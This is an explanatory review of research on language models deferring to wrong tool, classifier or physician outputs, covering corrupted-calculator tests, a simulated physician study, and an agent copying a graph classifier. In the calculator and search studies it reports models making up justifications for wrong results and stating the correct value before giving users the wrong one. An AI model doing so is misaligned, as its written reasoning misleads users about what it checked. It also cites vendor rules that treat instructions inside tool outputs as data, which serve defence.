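# Why language models repeat tool and specialist outputs without checking them, and whether fine-tuning on a few examples corrects this

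## What checking a tool means and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. On its own, it can draw only on what training stored in its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, so it lacks recent news and often makes mistakes in long arithmetic. Developers compensate by connecting models to tools, which are anything outside the model that it can call for information or computation, such as a search engine or a calculator. Some tools are specialists, meaning they are trained models themselves or experts in one domain. Examples include a medical classifier and a sub-agent, a second language model that takes on part of the task. A tool's output is called its return.

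A tool can return a wrong result, as when a search engine returns an outdated page or a classifier mislabels an image. The error is often silent, meaning that the wrong result arrives in the same format as a right one, with no error message. Language models frequently copy such results into their answers, sometimes on questions they answer correctly without a tool. Giving the tool's answer is called deference. It is overreliance only when the evidence available to the model did not justify it, and much of the difficulty in this field is distinguishing the two.

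### One tool call from question to answer

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, explains how a model uses tools. A conversation is a list of messages, each with a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. An opening message lists the available tools and describes what each does and the syntax it expects. The user asks a question, and the model either answers or writes a message to a tool, such as a search query. The software around the model runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation as a new message with the role "tool", and runs the model again on the longer conversation. The model may then call another tool or write its final answer.

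*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes the same sequence in symbols. The model constructs a tool input *i* from a task input *x*, the tool produces an output *o*, and the model uses *o* and whatever context *c* it has to produce a prediction *ŷ*. No step in this loop tests *o*. The model receives *o* as more text to read, and unless a developer has added a separate safeguard, any check has to take place in what the model writes next or in a further call.

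Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave models factual questions and altered the search results before the models read them. Researchers call altered results corrupted and correct, unaltered ones clean. When the question was who is chancellor of Germany, one set of altered results named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, and another gave the answer as "11". A model can catch "11" without information about German politics, because a number is not a person. Scholz is a plausible answer, so to catch that error the model must have learned who succeeded him, find a date in the results, or search again.

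A model can also check a tool earlier, when choosing it, because an accurate output may still not answer the question. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether AI agents recognise when they should not act, includes an example. Google's Gemini 3 Flash called a tool named verify_wellness_evidence, which does not assess whether events are spatially plausible. The model then took the tool's verdict as proof of something else, concluding that "timestamps have been verified and are in full alignment."

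Checking a wrong return successfully takes three steps, and a model can fail at any of them. It has to detect a problem, reject the value by keeping it out of the answer, and replace it with a better answer. The replacement can come from a second call, a fresh calculation or the model's fallback, which is what it can answer from its own knowledge when it gets no usable return. Sun and colleagues divide the work slightly differently, into detecting a failure, finding its source and planning a recovery, and treat detection as the precondition for the other two.

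A model can notice a wrong output and still repeat it. Yang and colleagues found reasoning traces (the working that some models write out before they answer) in which the model questioned a tool's output, and even stated the correct value, before giving the user the wrong one. A model can also notice and reject a wrong output but still answer incorrectly, for example by discarding "11" and then naming the wrong politician.

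### When deference is the right policy

Suppose a model alone answers 85% of a class of questions correctly, and a tool answers a share *r* of them correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, and that when both are wrong they give different answers. The two then disagree when only the tool is right, only the model is right, or neither is right.

With *r* = 0.99, only the tool is right on 0.99 × 0.15 = 14.85% of questions, only the model is right on 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.85%, and both are wrong on 0.15%. They disagree in all three cases, which make up 15.85% of questions, and the tool is right in 14.85 / 15.85, or about 94%, of those disagreements. A model that overruled this tool whenever they disagreed would nearly always replace a correct answer with a wrong one. With *r* = 0.70, only the tool is right on 10.5% of questions, only the model on 25.5%, and both are wrong on 4.5%,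 so the tool is right in about 26% of disagreements and the model in about 63%.

| Tool accuracy *r* | Share of questions with a disagreement | Tool right, when they disagree | Model right, when they disagree | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 16% | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 24% | 57% | 36% | 6% |
| 0.85 | 28% | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| 0.70 | 41% | 26% | 63% | 11% |

When the model and the tool disagree, the tool is more likely to be right if its accuracy, *r*, is higher than the model's own accuracy, *a*. This follows from the condition *r*(1 − *a*) > *a*(1 − *r*), which expands to *r* − *ar* > *a* − *ar* and simplifies to *r* > *a*.

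Correlated errors do not move that crossover. Both accuracies include the questions that tool and model both get right, so *r* − *a* always equals the share of questions only the tool gets right minus the share only the model gets right. But correlation invalidates the table, and with it the value of comparing answers as a check. Suppose a tool with *r* = 0.90 errs only on questions the model also gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer. A sub-agent built on a similar model could come close to this. Tool and model now disagree on just 5% of questions, and the tool is right on all of them. They agree on the 10% of questions the tool gets wrong, so a model that compares the tool's output with its own answer will catch none of the tool's errors.

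Averages can also hide differences between kinds of question. A model with 85% accuracy overall may almost never make mistakes adding two-digit numbers but be poor at logarithms, so *r* and *a* have to be specific to the kind of question being asked.

In practice the model seldom has a figure for *r*. Suppose it starts by assuming that the tool is equally likely to have *r* = 0.99 or *r* = 0.70. A disagreement is evidence for the lower value, because a worse tool produces more disagreements. After one disagreement, the probability that *r* = 0.99 falls from 50% to about 28%. The tool's answer then has about a 45% chance of being right, and the model's about 47%. If the starting probability of *r* = 0.99 were slightly higher, the tool's answer would be the more likely of the two to be right.

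In experiments with corrupted returns, replacing every correct value sets *r* to zero on the test questions without telling the model. A model that repeats these returns may be following a policy that usually serves users well. This defence applies much better to Scholz than to "11", where the return itself contains evidence that it is wrong.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies have published norms on this. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its model Claude to behave, classes tool results, documents, search results and the outputs of sub-agents as "conversational inputs", even when the sub-agents are copies of Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to judge such inputs by their source. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of content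 from low-quality or unreliable websites. It should treat any instructions inside an input as information to weigh, not as orders it must follow. Anthropic also says it might give Claude further guidelines on tool integrations.

In the terms of the worked example, Anthropic asks for a high starting estimate of *r* for established software and a low one for doubtful web pages. It doesn't specify whether Claude's own contrary answer counts as "clear evidence", but it should not when the tool has *r* = 0.99 and the model has *a* = 0.85.

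OpenAI's best-known rule on tool outputs is about who may give the model instructions, not whether a population figure on a web page is correct. It ranks the sources of instructions by authority and puts tool messages at the bottom, in a class labelled "No Authority". If a web page tells the model to add a certain link to its answer, the model should ignore that instruction. The October 2025 revision loosened the rule slightly. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, models may in some cases treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if that fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. The entries for the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions mention no change on tool outputs, though the August entry clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

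Under separate rules on factual accuracy, OpenAI asks its models to get factual claims right and, when they lack confidence, to gather more information with a tool, hedge, or explain that they cannot give a confident answer. When mistakes in reasoning or calculation seem likely, the model should sanity-check its final answer or compare several methods. OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

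These rules mostly treat tools as a way to fill gaps in the model's knowledge. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved answer uses a web search and names the website that gave the estimate. Giving a census figure without searching counts as a violation because the figure is probably out of date. This is sound advice when *r* exceeds *a*, but it gives the model little help when the search result is wrong. OpenAI adds that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document, so the rules describe OpenAI's aims and are not evidence of how its models behave.

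### What the measures count and what they miss

The adoption rate is the most direct measure of deference to wrong tool outputs. Yang and colleagues define it as how often injected wrong content appears in the final answer, among cases where a tool response contained that content. The rate combines questions the model could have answered without the tool with questions on which it had no better information. A low rate does not imply correct answers, since a refusal or a different wrong value also counts as non-adoption. The rate also excludes cases where the model never saw the wrong content, so it can't be calculated for a model that stops calling tools.

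The override rate deals with the first of these problems. It is the adoption rate on items the model answers correctly without the tool. Yang and colleagues include an item if the model gets it right in at least two of three independent attempts, and they call the share of correct answers across all such attempts base accuracy. A high override rate shows that wrong tool outputs replace answers the model can produce, but not that the model had firm grounds for those answers. An item the model gets right only half the time still has a 50% chance of passing the two-out-of-three filter, and deferring to a good tool on such an item is sensible.

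Some experiments use a tool's natural outputs, including its errors, and report agreement with the tool, or how often the final answer matches the return. With *r* = 0.90, *a* = 0.85 and independent errors, as before, a model that doesn't use the return will still match it on 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of questions because both are right on those questions. Agreement is therefore evidence of deference only when it is compared with the model's answers without the tool, or measured on cases where the tool errs.

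Accuracy with clean returns is the share of questions the model answers correctly when the tool is right. Taken alone it reveals nothing about checking, because a model that copies everything gets a perfect score. Its use is as a counterweight, as three imaginary models show, each right 85% of the time without tools:

| Policy | Adoption of corrupted returns | Accuracy with corrupted returns | Accuracy with clean returns |
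|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every return | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Ignores every return | 0% | 85% | 85% |
| Uses correct returns, rejects wrong ones | 0% | 85% | 100% |

The bottom row is selective reliance, the desired behaviour. In a test that uses only corrupted returns, a model that relies on tools selectively scores the same as one that has stopped using them. The two differ only in the last column, and the gap can be much wider than fifteen points. In Yang and colleagues' web-search task, fourteen models averaged 54.7% without a tool, while six of them averaged 94.2% with clean search results.

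Yang and colleagues found this trade-off when they prompted six models to compare returns with their prior knowledge and the constraints of the task. In web search, mean adoption of corrupted returns fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with clean returns also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. With a sub-agent as the tool, adoption fell from 39.0% to 29.3% and clean accuracy from 68.1% to 63.7%. With a code executor, the prompt did not lower clean accuracy. Even if every avoided adoption in web search became a correct answer, the 7.8-point gain on wrong returns would outweigh the 3.3-point loss on right ones only if about 30% or more of returns were wrong, an error rate few people would accept from a search engine.

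### Prompting, fine-tuning and other training

That prompt did not change the models' weights, and neither does few-shot prompting, in which a developer puts a few worked examples in the prompt before the real question. Sun and colleagues used five examples in some of their tests. The examples affect the answer only while they are in the prompt, so a new conversation without them starts from the same model as before.

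In few-shot fine-tuning, unlike few-shot prompting, the developer uses a small set of examples to adjust the model's weights and can then leave the examples out of the prompt. The change persists in every later conversation, including those unrelated to the examples, so side effects on clean returns matter more than they do with prompting. Researchers use "few" for anything from a handful of examples to about a thousand.

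The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. For each input, SFT raises the probability that the model assigns to the desired output, token by token. For tool use, the input could be a question with a wrong tool result, and the desired output an answer that rejects the result. If every example ends in a rejection, the model can fit the data by learning to always reject, without checking whether the result is wrong.

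In preference training, the developer supplies a better and a worse response to the same input, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Yang and colleagues used a common version, direct preference optimization (DPO). Both responses in each of their pairs came after the same corrupted return, and in the preferred one the model resisted it.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Yang and colleagues used a variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several responses to the same question against one another. The developer doesn't have to write example answers, but must choose what to reward and which tool outputs to train on. Yang and colleagues rewarded correct answers with both clean and corrupted outputs. If all the outputs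 were corrupted, a model could get much of the reward by ignoring its tools.

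## A broken calculator and wrong answers from physicians

The early tests of this behaviour, from 2023 and 2024, used models that have since been replaced, so their scores do not describe current systems. However, Yang and colleagues found that four leading models of 2026 still adopted corrupted search results about half the time. The early tests changed only the prompt, so they still give the clearest evidence of how much a warning or a few worked examples can do without training.

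### Where a tool's error comes from

Sun and colleagues sort tool errors by whether they come from the input, the context or the tool itself. Input errors include entering "15 x 58" into a calculator that expects an asterisk, which normally produces an error message, and entering an ambiguous search query, which produces ordinary-looking results. Context errors come from missing information, as when a household robot has to plan around objects inside a cupboard it hasn't opened. The tool itself can also fail even when the input and context are perfect, as when an object detector labels a tomato as an apple.

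Not every error matters. Sun and colleagues write *d*(*o*, *o\**) for the distance between a tool's output *o* and the ideal output *o\**, and set a threshold *ε* beyond which the final result gets worse:

*d*(*o*, *o\**) > *ε* ⟹ *s*(*ŷ* | *o*) < *s*(*ŷ* | *o\**)

Here *s* is the score on the whole task and *ŷ* is the model's final answer. A robot sent to fetch a tomato will fail if its detector labels the tomato an apple, but it can still succeed if the detector mislabels the bread. The output stays within *ε* if the input, the context and the tool each stay within their own thresholds.

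How a model should fix an error depends on where the error came from. A model can rewrite a bad input or gather missing context, which Sun and colleagues call refining. If the tool itself is faulty, rewording the request won't help, so the model has to replace it with another tool or do the work itself. The main experiment by Sun and colleagues tests only this second case, by giving models a calculator that returns wrong numbers for correct inputs.

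### Three wrong answers to one sum

Sun and colleagues generated 300 equations, each with three random whole numbers and two operations chosen from addition, subtraction and multiplication. The numbers ran from −20 to 20 in the easy equations, from −100 to 100 in the medium ones and from −1000 to 1000 in the hard ones.

One of the paper's examples is (2 + 3) * 5, which equals 25. Each corrupted result had a changed digit (21), digits added or removed to shift the magnitude (205), or a flipped sign (−25). A model can catch all three without finding the exact answer. A whole number times 5 ends in 0 or 5, which rules out 21. The result 205 is too large because 2 + 3 is less than 10, so the answer must be less than 50. And −25 is impossible because adding and multiplying positive numbers never gives a negative one.

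The prompt contained the question, an instruction to refer to the tool output, the expression with the calculator's result, and a space for reasoning before the answer. A model that answered 21 was therefore partly following the instruction, and it could not run the calculator itself to check the result. Later designs come closer to real use. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 call mathematical tools themselves, and a hidden program corrupts at most one result per trial, so repeating the call can expose the error.

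Sun and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Cohere's Command-R and Command-R+, and Google's Gemini 1.5. A correct calculator raised accuracy to between 86.3% and 98.7%, 8 to 23 points above each model's best score without one. With the broken calculator, GPT-3.5 fell from 85.3%, its best score without a calculator, to 22.7%, and Command-R fell from 63.3% to 16.0%. Command-R+ lost 20.6 points, GPT-4 lost 13.7 and Gemini lost 6.6. (The paper's text gives the largest fall as 47%, but its table shows a fall of 62.6 points for GPT-3.5.) All three corruptions lowered accuracy sharply, except that flipped signs did not do so for GPT-4 and Gemini.

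Models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. If the calculator wrongly returned 21, for example, this would mean writing steps that seemed to lead to 21. A model's written steps are therefore poor evidence that it checked the number.

Even so, repeating the calculator's results without checking them would raise GPT-3.5's score overall if fewer than about 18% of them were wrong. Compared with its best unaided score, it scored 13.4 points higher when the results were correct and 62.6 points lower when they were wrong.

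### What warnings and worked examples changed

Part of the measured fall comes from a difference in prompts. Most of the best no-tool scores came from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and included five worked examples, while the broken-calculator scores came from a plainer prompt. All results in the table below use step-by-step prompting. The table also shows the effect of a disclaimer warning the model that the tool can sometimes be wrong and asking it to verify the tool's output.

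| Accuracy (%) | No calculator | Broken calculator | Broken, with disclaimer | Broken, with worked examples | Broken, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80 | 46 | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| GPT-4 | 89 | 86 | 89 | 90 | 91 |
| Command-R | 52 | 29 | 42 | 11 | 23 |
| Command-R+ | 76 | 60 | 84 | 71 | 82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90 | 93 | 95 | 94 | 94 |

On this fairer comparison, the broken calculator lowers GPT-4's score by only 3 points and Gemini's not at all, but it still lowers GPT-3.5's by 34. Adding the two-sentence disclaimer to the prompt raises GPT-3.5 from 46% to 81%, about what it scores alone. This suggests the model could already do most of these sums, and the disclaimer was enough to make it use that ability.

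Sun and colleagues also tried adding a confidence score or a checklist to the prompt. With step-by-step reasoning, these brought GPT-3.5 to 79% and 80%, but a generic disclaimer did as well. The score and the checklist both contained help that a real tool seldom provides. The researchers calculated the score from the edit distance between the correct and corrupted results (the number of characters to insert, delete or change), so it carried information about the right answer. The checklist asked about the sign, the magnitude and the digits, which were exactly what they had corrupted.

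The warnings did not always help. Without step-by-step prompting, none of them raised Command-R above 16%, and the confidence score lowered Gemini from 84% to 76%.

Worked examples had the most uneven effect. They raised GPT-3.5 from 46% to 87% and Command-R+ from 60% to 71%, but cut Command-R from 29% to 11%. Without a calculator, examples raised Command-R from 52% to 63%, so an inability to learn from examples doesn't explain the drop. Adding the disclaimer to the examples brought Command-R back only to 23%, compared with 42% for the disclaimer alone. Combining examples with the confidence score raised it to 53%, its best result with a broken calculator.

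All of these figures come from wrong results only, so they can't show whether the disclaimer made any model more selective.

### Noticing an error without having to fix it

In another test, Sun and colleagues mixed the 300 corrupted results with 300 correct ones and asked the models only to accept or reject each one. A model that accepted every result would score 50%.

GPT-3.5 scored 79% with no warning and no step-by-step prompting, so it must have rejected at least 58% of the wrong results, even if it accepted every correct one. Under the equivalent prompt in the first test, it answered only 23% of the same equations correctly. So on at least 35% of the equations, GPT-3.5 rejected the wrong result when asked to judge it but still gave a wrong answer when asked to solve the equation. Inability to do the arithmetic explains only part of this, because GPT-3.5 could solve 61% of the equations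 when asked directly with no calculator in the prompt.

Much of the disclaimer's gain on wrong results probably came from making the models distrust the calculator in general. Without warnings, the smaller models' verdicts mostly erred by accepting wrong results. With warnings, they leaned heavily towards rejection, even of many correct results. Under step-by-step prompting, the disclaimer that had raised GPT-3.5's answer accuracy from 46% to 81% slightly lowered its verdict accuracy, from 70% to 67%. Command-R's verdict accuracy did rise, from 59% to 68%, and GPT-4's was already 96%.

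Prompting models to reason step by step sometimes made their verdicts less accurate. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 79% to 70%, and Command-R+'s fell from 83% to 73%. Most errors under this prompting were rejections of correct results, which happened when the model miscopied a term of the equation, reached a wrong answer, and concluded that the calculator was wrong.

How often models rejected a wrong answer was much more closely related to its edit distance from the correct answer than to the numerical size of the error. For example, the three corruptions of 25 are each one edit away from it but miss by 4, 180 and 50. Rejections were much rarer when the correct answer was above a million. Models were also better at catching errors in sums they could solve themselves, but GPT-4, Gemini and Command-R+ caught most errors even in sums they got wrong.

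### A simulated household robot

The calculator's errors were artificial, so Sun and colleagues also collected natural errors from ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot follows household instructions. An object detector lists what the robot's camera sees, and an action planner uses that list to choose the next move, so a mislabelled tomato can send the robot to the wrong object.

The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the camera image, the state of the task and one module's output, and asked them to accept or reject the output. The test covered 214 detector outputs and 490 planned actions. The models were supposed to accept a detector output if its only mistakes were about objects irrelevant to the task.

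Sun and colleagues scored the verdicts with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that are flagged) on a scale up to 100. Across models and prompts, F1 ranged from 56 to 69 for the detector and from 40 to 65 for the planner. The checklist raised Gemini's planner score from 49 to 63, and step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's from 43 to 57, but confidence scores did not help. Scores of 60 to 70 are not high, although Sun and colleagues present them as a sign of ability. If half the outputs were wrong and F1 measured rejections, a model that rejected everything would score 67.

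Here too the models rejected many acceptable detector outputs, and their accuracy was extremely low on outputs with no mistakes. They were better at identifying the detector's mistakes than at judging whether those mistakes mattered for the task. Of the planner's actions, moving forward was the hardest to judge, because the only clue was the space in front of the robot.

### Physicians who are right, wrong or sometimes right

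A physician's opinion is harder to check than a sum, and a model has more reason to respect it. *Can LLMs Correct Physicians, Yet?* (Sayin, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would correct a physician. It used 445 yes-or-no questions from PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, each supplied with the research abstract needed to answer it. In the prompt, a simulated physician gave an answer and asked for the model's view. The model's instructions were to validate or challenge that answer.

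The models were Llama 2, Mistral and Meditron, which was trained on medical text. Each had about seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. Alone, they answered between 79% and 85% of the questions correctly.

Before each test question, the prompt contained simulated exchanges in which an assistant confirmed a physician's correct answers and corrected wrong ones. In one exchange, the physician denied that vitamin C helps to prevent a pain syndrome after wrist fractures, and the assistant answered that it does and recommended a daily dose. Sayin and colleagues arranged these examples in four different orders.

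Every answer is yes or no, so their accuracy figures show how often each model followed the physician. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct physician answers the model followed, then the percentage of wrong ones. A model that ignored the physician and was right 84% of the time would score 84 / 16.

| Followed when right / when wrong (%) | Arrangement 1 | Arrangement 2 | Arrangement 3 | Arrangement 4 |
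|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron | 22 / 21 | 97 / 93 | 54 / 49 | 85 / 63 |
| Llama 2 | 84 / 43 | 96 / 86 | 91 / 81 | 83 / 48 |
| Mistral | 43 / 5 | 70 / 15 | 47 / 5 | 66 / 10 |

Meditron followed about a fifth of the physician's answers in the first arrangement of the examples and more than nine-tenths in the second. In both, it followed correct and incorrect answers at almost the same rate. Sayin and colleagues attribute the pattern to the weight Meditron gives to the last examples in the prompt.

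Mistral rejected 85% to 95% of the physicians' wrong answers, which makes it look the best at correcting them, but it also rejected 30% to 57% of their correct answers. Working alone, it got 16% of the questions wrong. The paper's abstract highlights a physician who is right 38% of the time (by always answering "no") and reports that Mistral raises accuracy to as much as 74%, which is below the 84% Mistral scored without a physician.

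Sayin and colleagues also simulated more realistic physicians, who were right 70% to 95% of the time. Ideally a model would combine its own knowledge with the physician's and do better than either. This did not happen in any of the 72 combinations of model, arrangement and physician. With a physician who was right 95% of the time, Llama 2 scored between 81% and 92%, so it would have done better to repeat every answer. Mistral scored between 46% and 71%, so it would have done better to ignore the physician.

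Wrong answers were more persuasive when they came with explanations. The researchers had GPT-4 write a plausible explanation for each answer, right or wrong. When the physician was always wrong, Llama 2's accuracy dropped from 14–57% with bare answers to 0–5% with explanations. Mistral's dropped from 85–95% to 50–60%, although it scored at least 87% with explanations from a physician who was always right. A model could reject at least one of the wrong explanations by reading it closely. In a worked example in the prompt, the physician argued that emergency patients know when they have not understood their care, but conceded that this view was "not supported by the evidence".

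The physician was simulated and took the role of the user, whom chat models learn to accommodate. The results may therefore not carry over to a specialist that answers as a tool. Larger versions of the models, with 70 billion weights, did worse, but three different models gave nearly identical scores in every condition, which suggests a fault in the set-up more than an effect of size.

### When four examples did worse than one

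The physician study varied the order of the examples. A year earlier, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, had varied their content and number. They added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school mathematics problems that models could solve. In one problem, Maria buys soap that lasts two months, and the added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. Varying the added sentences produced about 58,000 problems, from which they sampled 4,000. They ran most of their tests on Codex, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family.

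With one worked example in the prompt, Codex solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of those with an irrelevant sentence added. When the worked example also contained an irrelevant sentence, which its solution ignored, accuracy on the altered problems rose to 76.8%. An instruction that the model could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy slightly more, to 77.8%. Both changes slightly lowered accuracy on a separate set of ordinary problems, from 60.3% to 59.3% with the new example and to 58.8% with the instruction.

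Shi and colleagues then compared their single example with a set of four that earlier researchers had found to work well:

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary problems | Irrelevant sentence, two-step problems | Irrelevant sentence, longer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example | 60.3 | 73.6 | 70.8 |
| Four examples | 66.3 | 78.0 | 69.4 |
| One example, with instruction | 58.8 | 79.0 | 76.0 |
| Four examples, with instruction | 66.5 | 79.2 | 70.6 |

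The four examples helped on ordinary problems but made the model less robust on longer problems with an irrelevant sentence, with a loss of 1.4 points without the instruction and 5.4 points with it. Shi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the model follows the particular examples too closely. Accuracy on two-step problems rose or held steady. The set of four also included problems with longer solutions, so the comparison changed more than the number of examples.

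An irrelevant sentence is also easier for a model to handle than a wrong tool result, because the model can always ignore it without losing anything useful. The model usually needs a tool's output, so it has to detect when that output is unreliable.

### Why prompt examples do not settle what fine-tuning does

In these experiments, a few lines of prompt could change how often a model followed another source, sometimes from almost never to almost always. They were much less reliable at making the model follow the source only when the source was right. But GPT-3.5's improvement with the disclaimer shows that a model can be able to resist a wrong result and still not do so. If a model already has this ability, a small set of training examples might be enough to get the model to use it.

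None of the three studies tested fine-tuning as a correction. Sun and colleagues expected it to improve the robot results but did not try it. Some of the problems with prompt examples may not arise in training. A fine-tuned model answers without the examples in its prompt, so it can't give extra weight to whichever came last, as Meditron seems to have done. Later experiments also train on about 1,000 examples instead of a handful, which is enough to include many kinds of error as well as correct results.

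Fine-tuning is also riskier than prompting. If it produced a distrust of correct answers like the one Mistral showed, a developer could not undo it by deleting a prompt.

There is some evidence that training on failures can work. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that a method called PALADIN trained agents on tool-use sessions with injected execution errors and raised their recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. A recovery rate covers only the runs in which something went wrong, so it doesn't show how the trained agents treat correct results. Success with execution errors also doesn't guarantee success with silent ones. The same paper describes ToolMaze, a test of agents on tasks that offer alternative tools. Recovery in that test fell most when the failure came without an explicit signal, which the ToolMaze researchers attributed to too much trust in corrupted outputs.

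## An agent that copies a specialist classifier

In most of the early tests, the researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves and put them into the prompt. In *When the Tool Decides* (June 2026), Wang and Vemuri instead let a model call a real specialist, a trained classifier that makes its own mistakes. The task was to sort computer science papers into 40 subject classes. The papers came from ogbn-arxiv, a standard collection of about 169,000 papers and the citations between them. The papers' authors and moderators of the preprint site arXiv chose each paper's class by hand, according to *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), which introduced the collection.

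### How the classifier uses citations

The classifier is a graph neural network, a model that uses the links between items as well as their content. It starts with a list of numbers that summarises each paper's text. Each layer then blends a paper's numbers with those of the papers it cites or that cite it, and a final step uses the result to assign the paper a class. Wang and Vemuri used two layers, so a prediction can draw on papers two citations away. After training the network, they froze it, so its weights no longer changed.

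Blending helps when a paper's neighbours belong to its own class and can mislead when they don't. A paper's local homophily is the share of its neighbours in its own class, so a paper with eight of its ten neighbours in its class has a local homophily of 0.8. In *Glance for Context*, Loveland, Yang and Koutra (2025) found that graph networks did best where homophily was high, while language models did better as it fell.

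Wang and Vemuri divided their test papers into three groups by local homophily (below 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.7 or above). In each of five runs, they retrained the classifier and drew 50 papers per group, for 750 in all. The agent never saw a paper's homophily, which nobody can calculate without knowing the paper's class.

### Four ways to sort the same papers

The language model was Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, mainly in the version with 7 billion parameters (weights). Wang and Vemuri compared four arms, or conditions:

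- **Agent with the classifier.** The model could call three tools. One returned a predicted class and a confidence figure, another a score for how likely the classifier was to be wrong on this paper, and the last the probability of a link to a given neighbour.
- **Agent with neighbour labels.** The model could look up as many as ten neighbours and see the classes of those in the training set, but not their text.
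- **Classifier alone.** No language model took part.
- **Agent without graph tools.** The model had only the title and abstract, cut to 500 characters, which the other two agents also received.

| Correct answers (%) | Low homophily | Middle | High homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the classifier | 29 | 44 | 71 |
| Classifier alone | 30 | 44 | 71 |
| Agent with neighbour labels | 13 | 40 | 81 |
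| Agent without graph tools | 16 | 20 | 42 |
| At least one of the three agents right | 41 | 62 | 93 |

The agent with the classifier gave the classifier's answer on 97.6% of papers in the low and middle groups and 99.2% in the high group. It relied on the classifier for these answers, since its answers without tools were the same on only 17% to 37% of papers.

In 83% of queries, the agent made one call, read the predicted class and answered. It didn't make a second call to get the error score, although according to the tool description, a higher score meant the classifier was more likely to be wrong. Wang and Vemuri don't report how well the score predicts errors, so it is unclear whether a second call would have helped.

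### Whether copying was a mistake

Always copying the classifier was a better policy for the agent than always giving its own answer, although Wang and Vemuri call the agent a parrot and conclude that it exercises no judgement. The classifier was more accurate than the unaided agent in every group, by 14, 24 and 29 points, and copying it raised the agent's average score from about 26% to 48%. To do better than copying, the agent would have needed evidence about which individual papers the classifier had got wrong.

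The prompt also limited how the agent could weigh such evidence. It told the agent to call tools and gather evidence before answering, but to write exactly one line at each step, either a tool call or a class number. The agent therefore could not compare the prediction with the abstract in writing before it answered. The high agreement is good evidence of how this model uses a prediction when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning, and weaker evidence about agents that reason first.

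An unaided score of 26% is also low for this task. In *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (Finkelshtein, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini correctly sorted 68.1% of papers from the same collection when given only their titles. GPT-5 reached 76.5% when it could write code to query the citation graph. A simple method that spreads known labels along citation links, without a language model, scored 68.0%.

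Wang and Vemuri's classifier looks weak too. *Open Graph Benchmark* reports 71.7% accuracy for a standard graph network, but in an earlier run on a random sample of papers, Wang and Vemuri could reach only 64.7% even by picking the best available answer for each paper. A model as good as o4-mini would have had much more reason to overrule this classifier than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen did.

### Model size and model family

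On average, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with the classifier about 60% of the time, the 3-billion model 97% and the 7-billion model 98%. A smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, rarely managed to call the tool. Wang and Vemuri conclude that stronger models defer more.

However, nearly all of the rise came between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the 1.5-billion model had no good reason to disagree with the classifier. Without tools, it got at most 10% of any group right. With the classifier, it scored 12 to 28 points below the classifier alone, so it would have scored higher by copying every answer. The larger models more reliably passed on the answers of a tool that was far more accurate than they were.

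Two other models of about 7 billion parameters copied much less. Mistral agreed with the classifier on 53% of papers and OLMo 2 on 60%. Wang and Vemuri used English prompts for this comparison instead of their original Chinese ones, and Qwen still agreed 97.8% of the time, so near-total copying is partly a trait of Qwen. Disagreeing with the classifier did not make the other two models more accurate than it, since they scored 32% and 36% and the classifier scored 49%.

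By contrast, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) compared four Claude models and found that higher-tier models deferred to a tool much less. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about a medical image and could then call a tool that returned a false finding. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned a correct answer in 83.3% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 42.9%, Sonnet 5 in 20.0% and Opus 5 in 7.7%.

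This was a pilot with 13 to 18 usable cases per model, and the models ran with different reasoning settings. Sonnet 5 often didn't call the tool, and when it did, it gave up its correct answer in 37.5% of cases. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false, so it seems to have resisted mostly by ignoring the tool. When Roy and colleagues presented the same false finding as a radiologist's statement in the conversation, Opus 5 gave up its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases.

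### The oracle gap

To measure how much deference hurts performance, Wang and Vemuri used an oracle, a hypothetical chooser that knows the right answers. For each paper, it picks a correct answer if any of the three agents gave one. The last row of the table above shows its score. The oracle gap is that score minus the score of the agent with the classifier. It can't be negative, because the oracle is right whenever that agent is.

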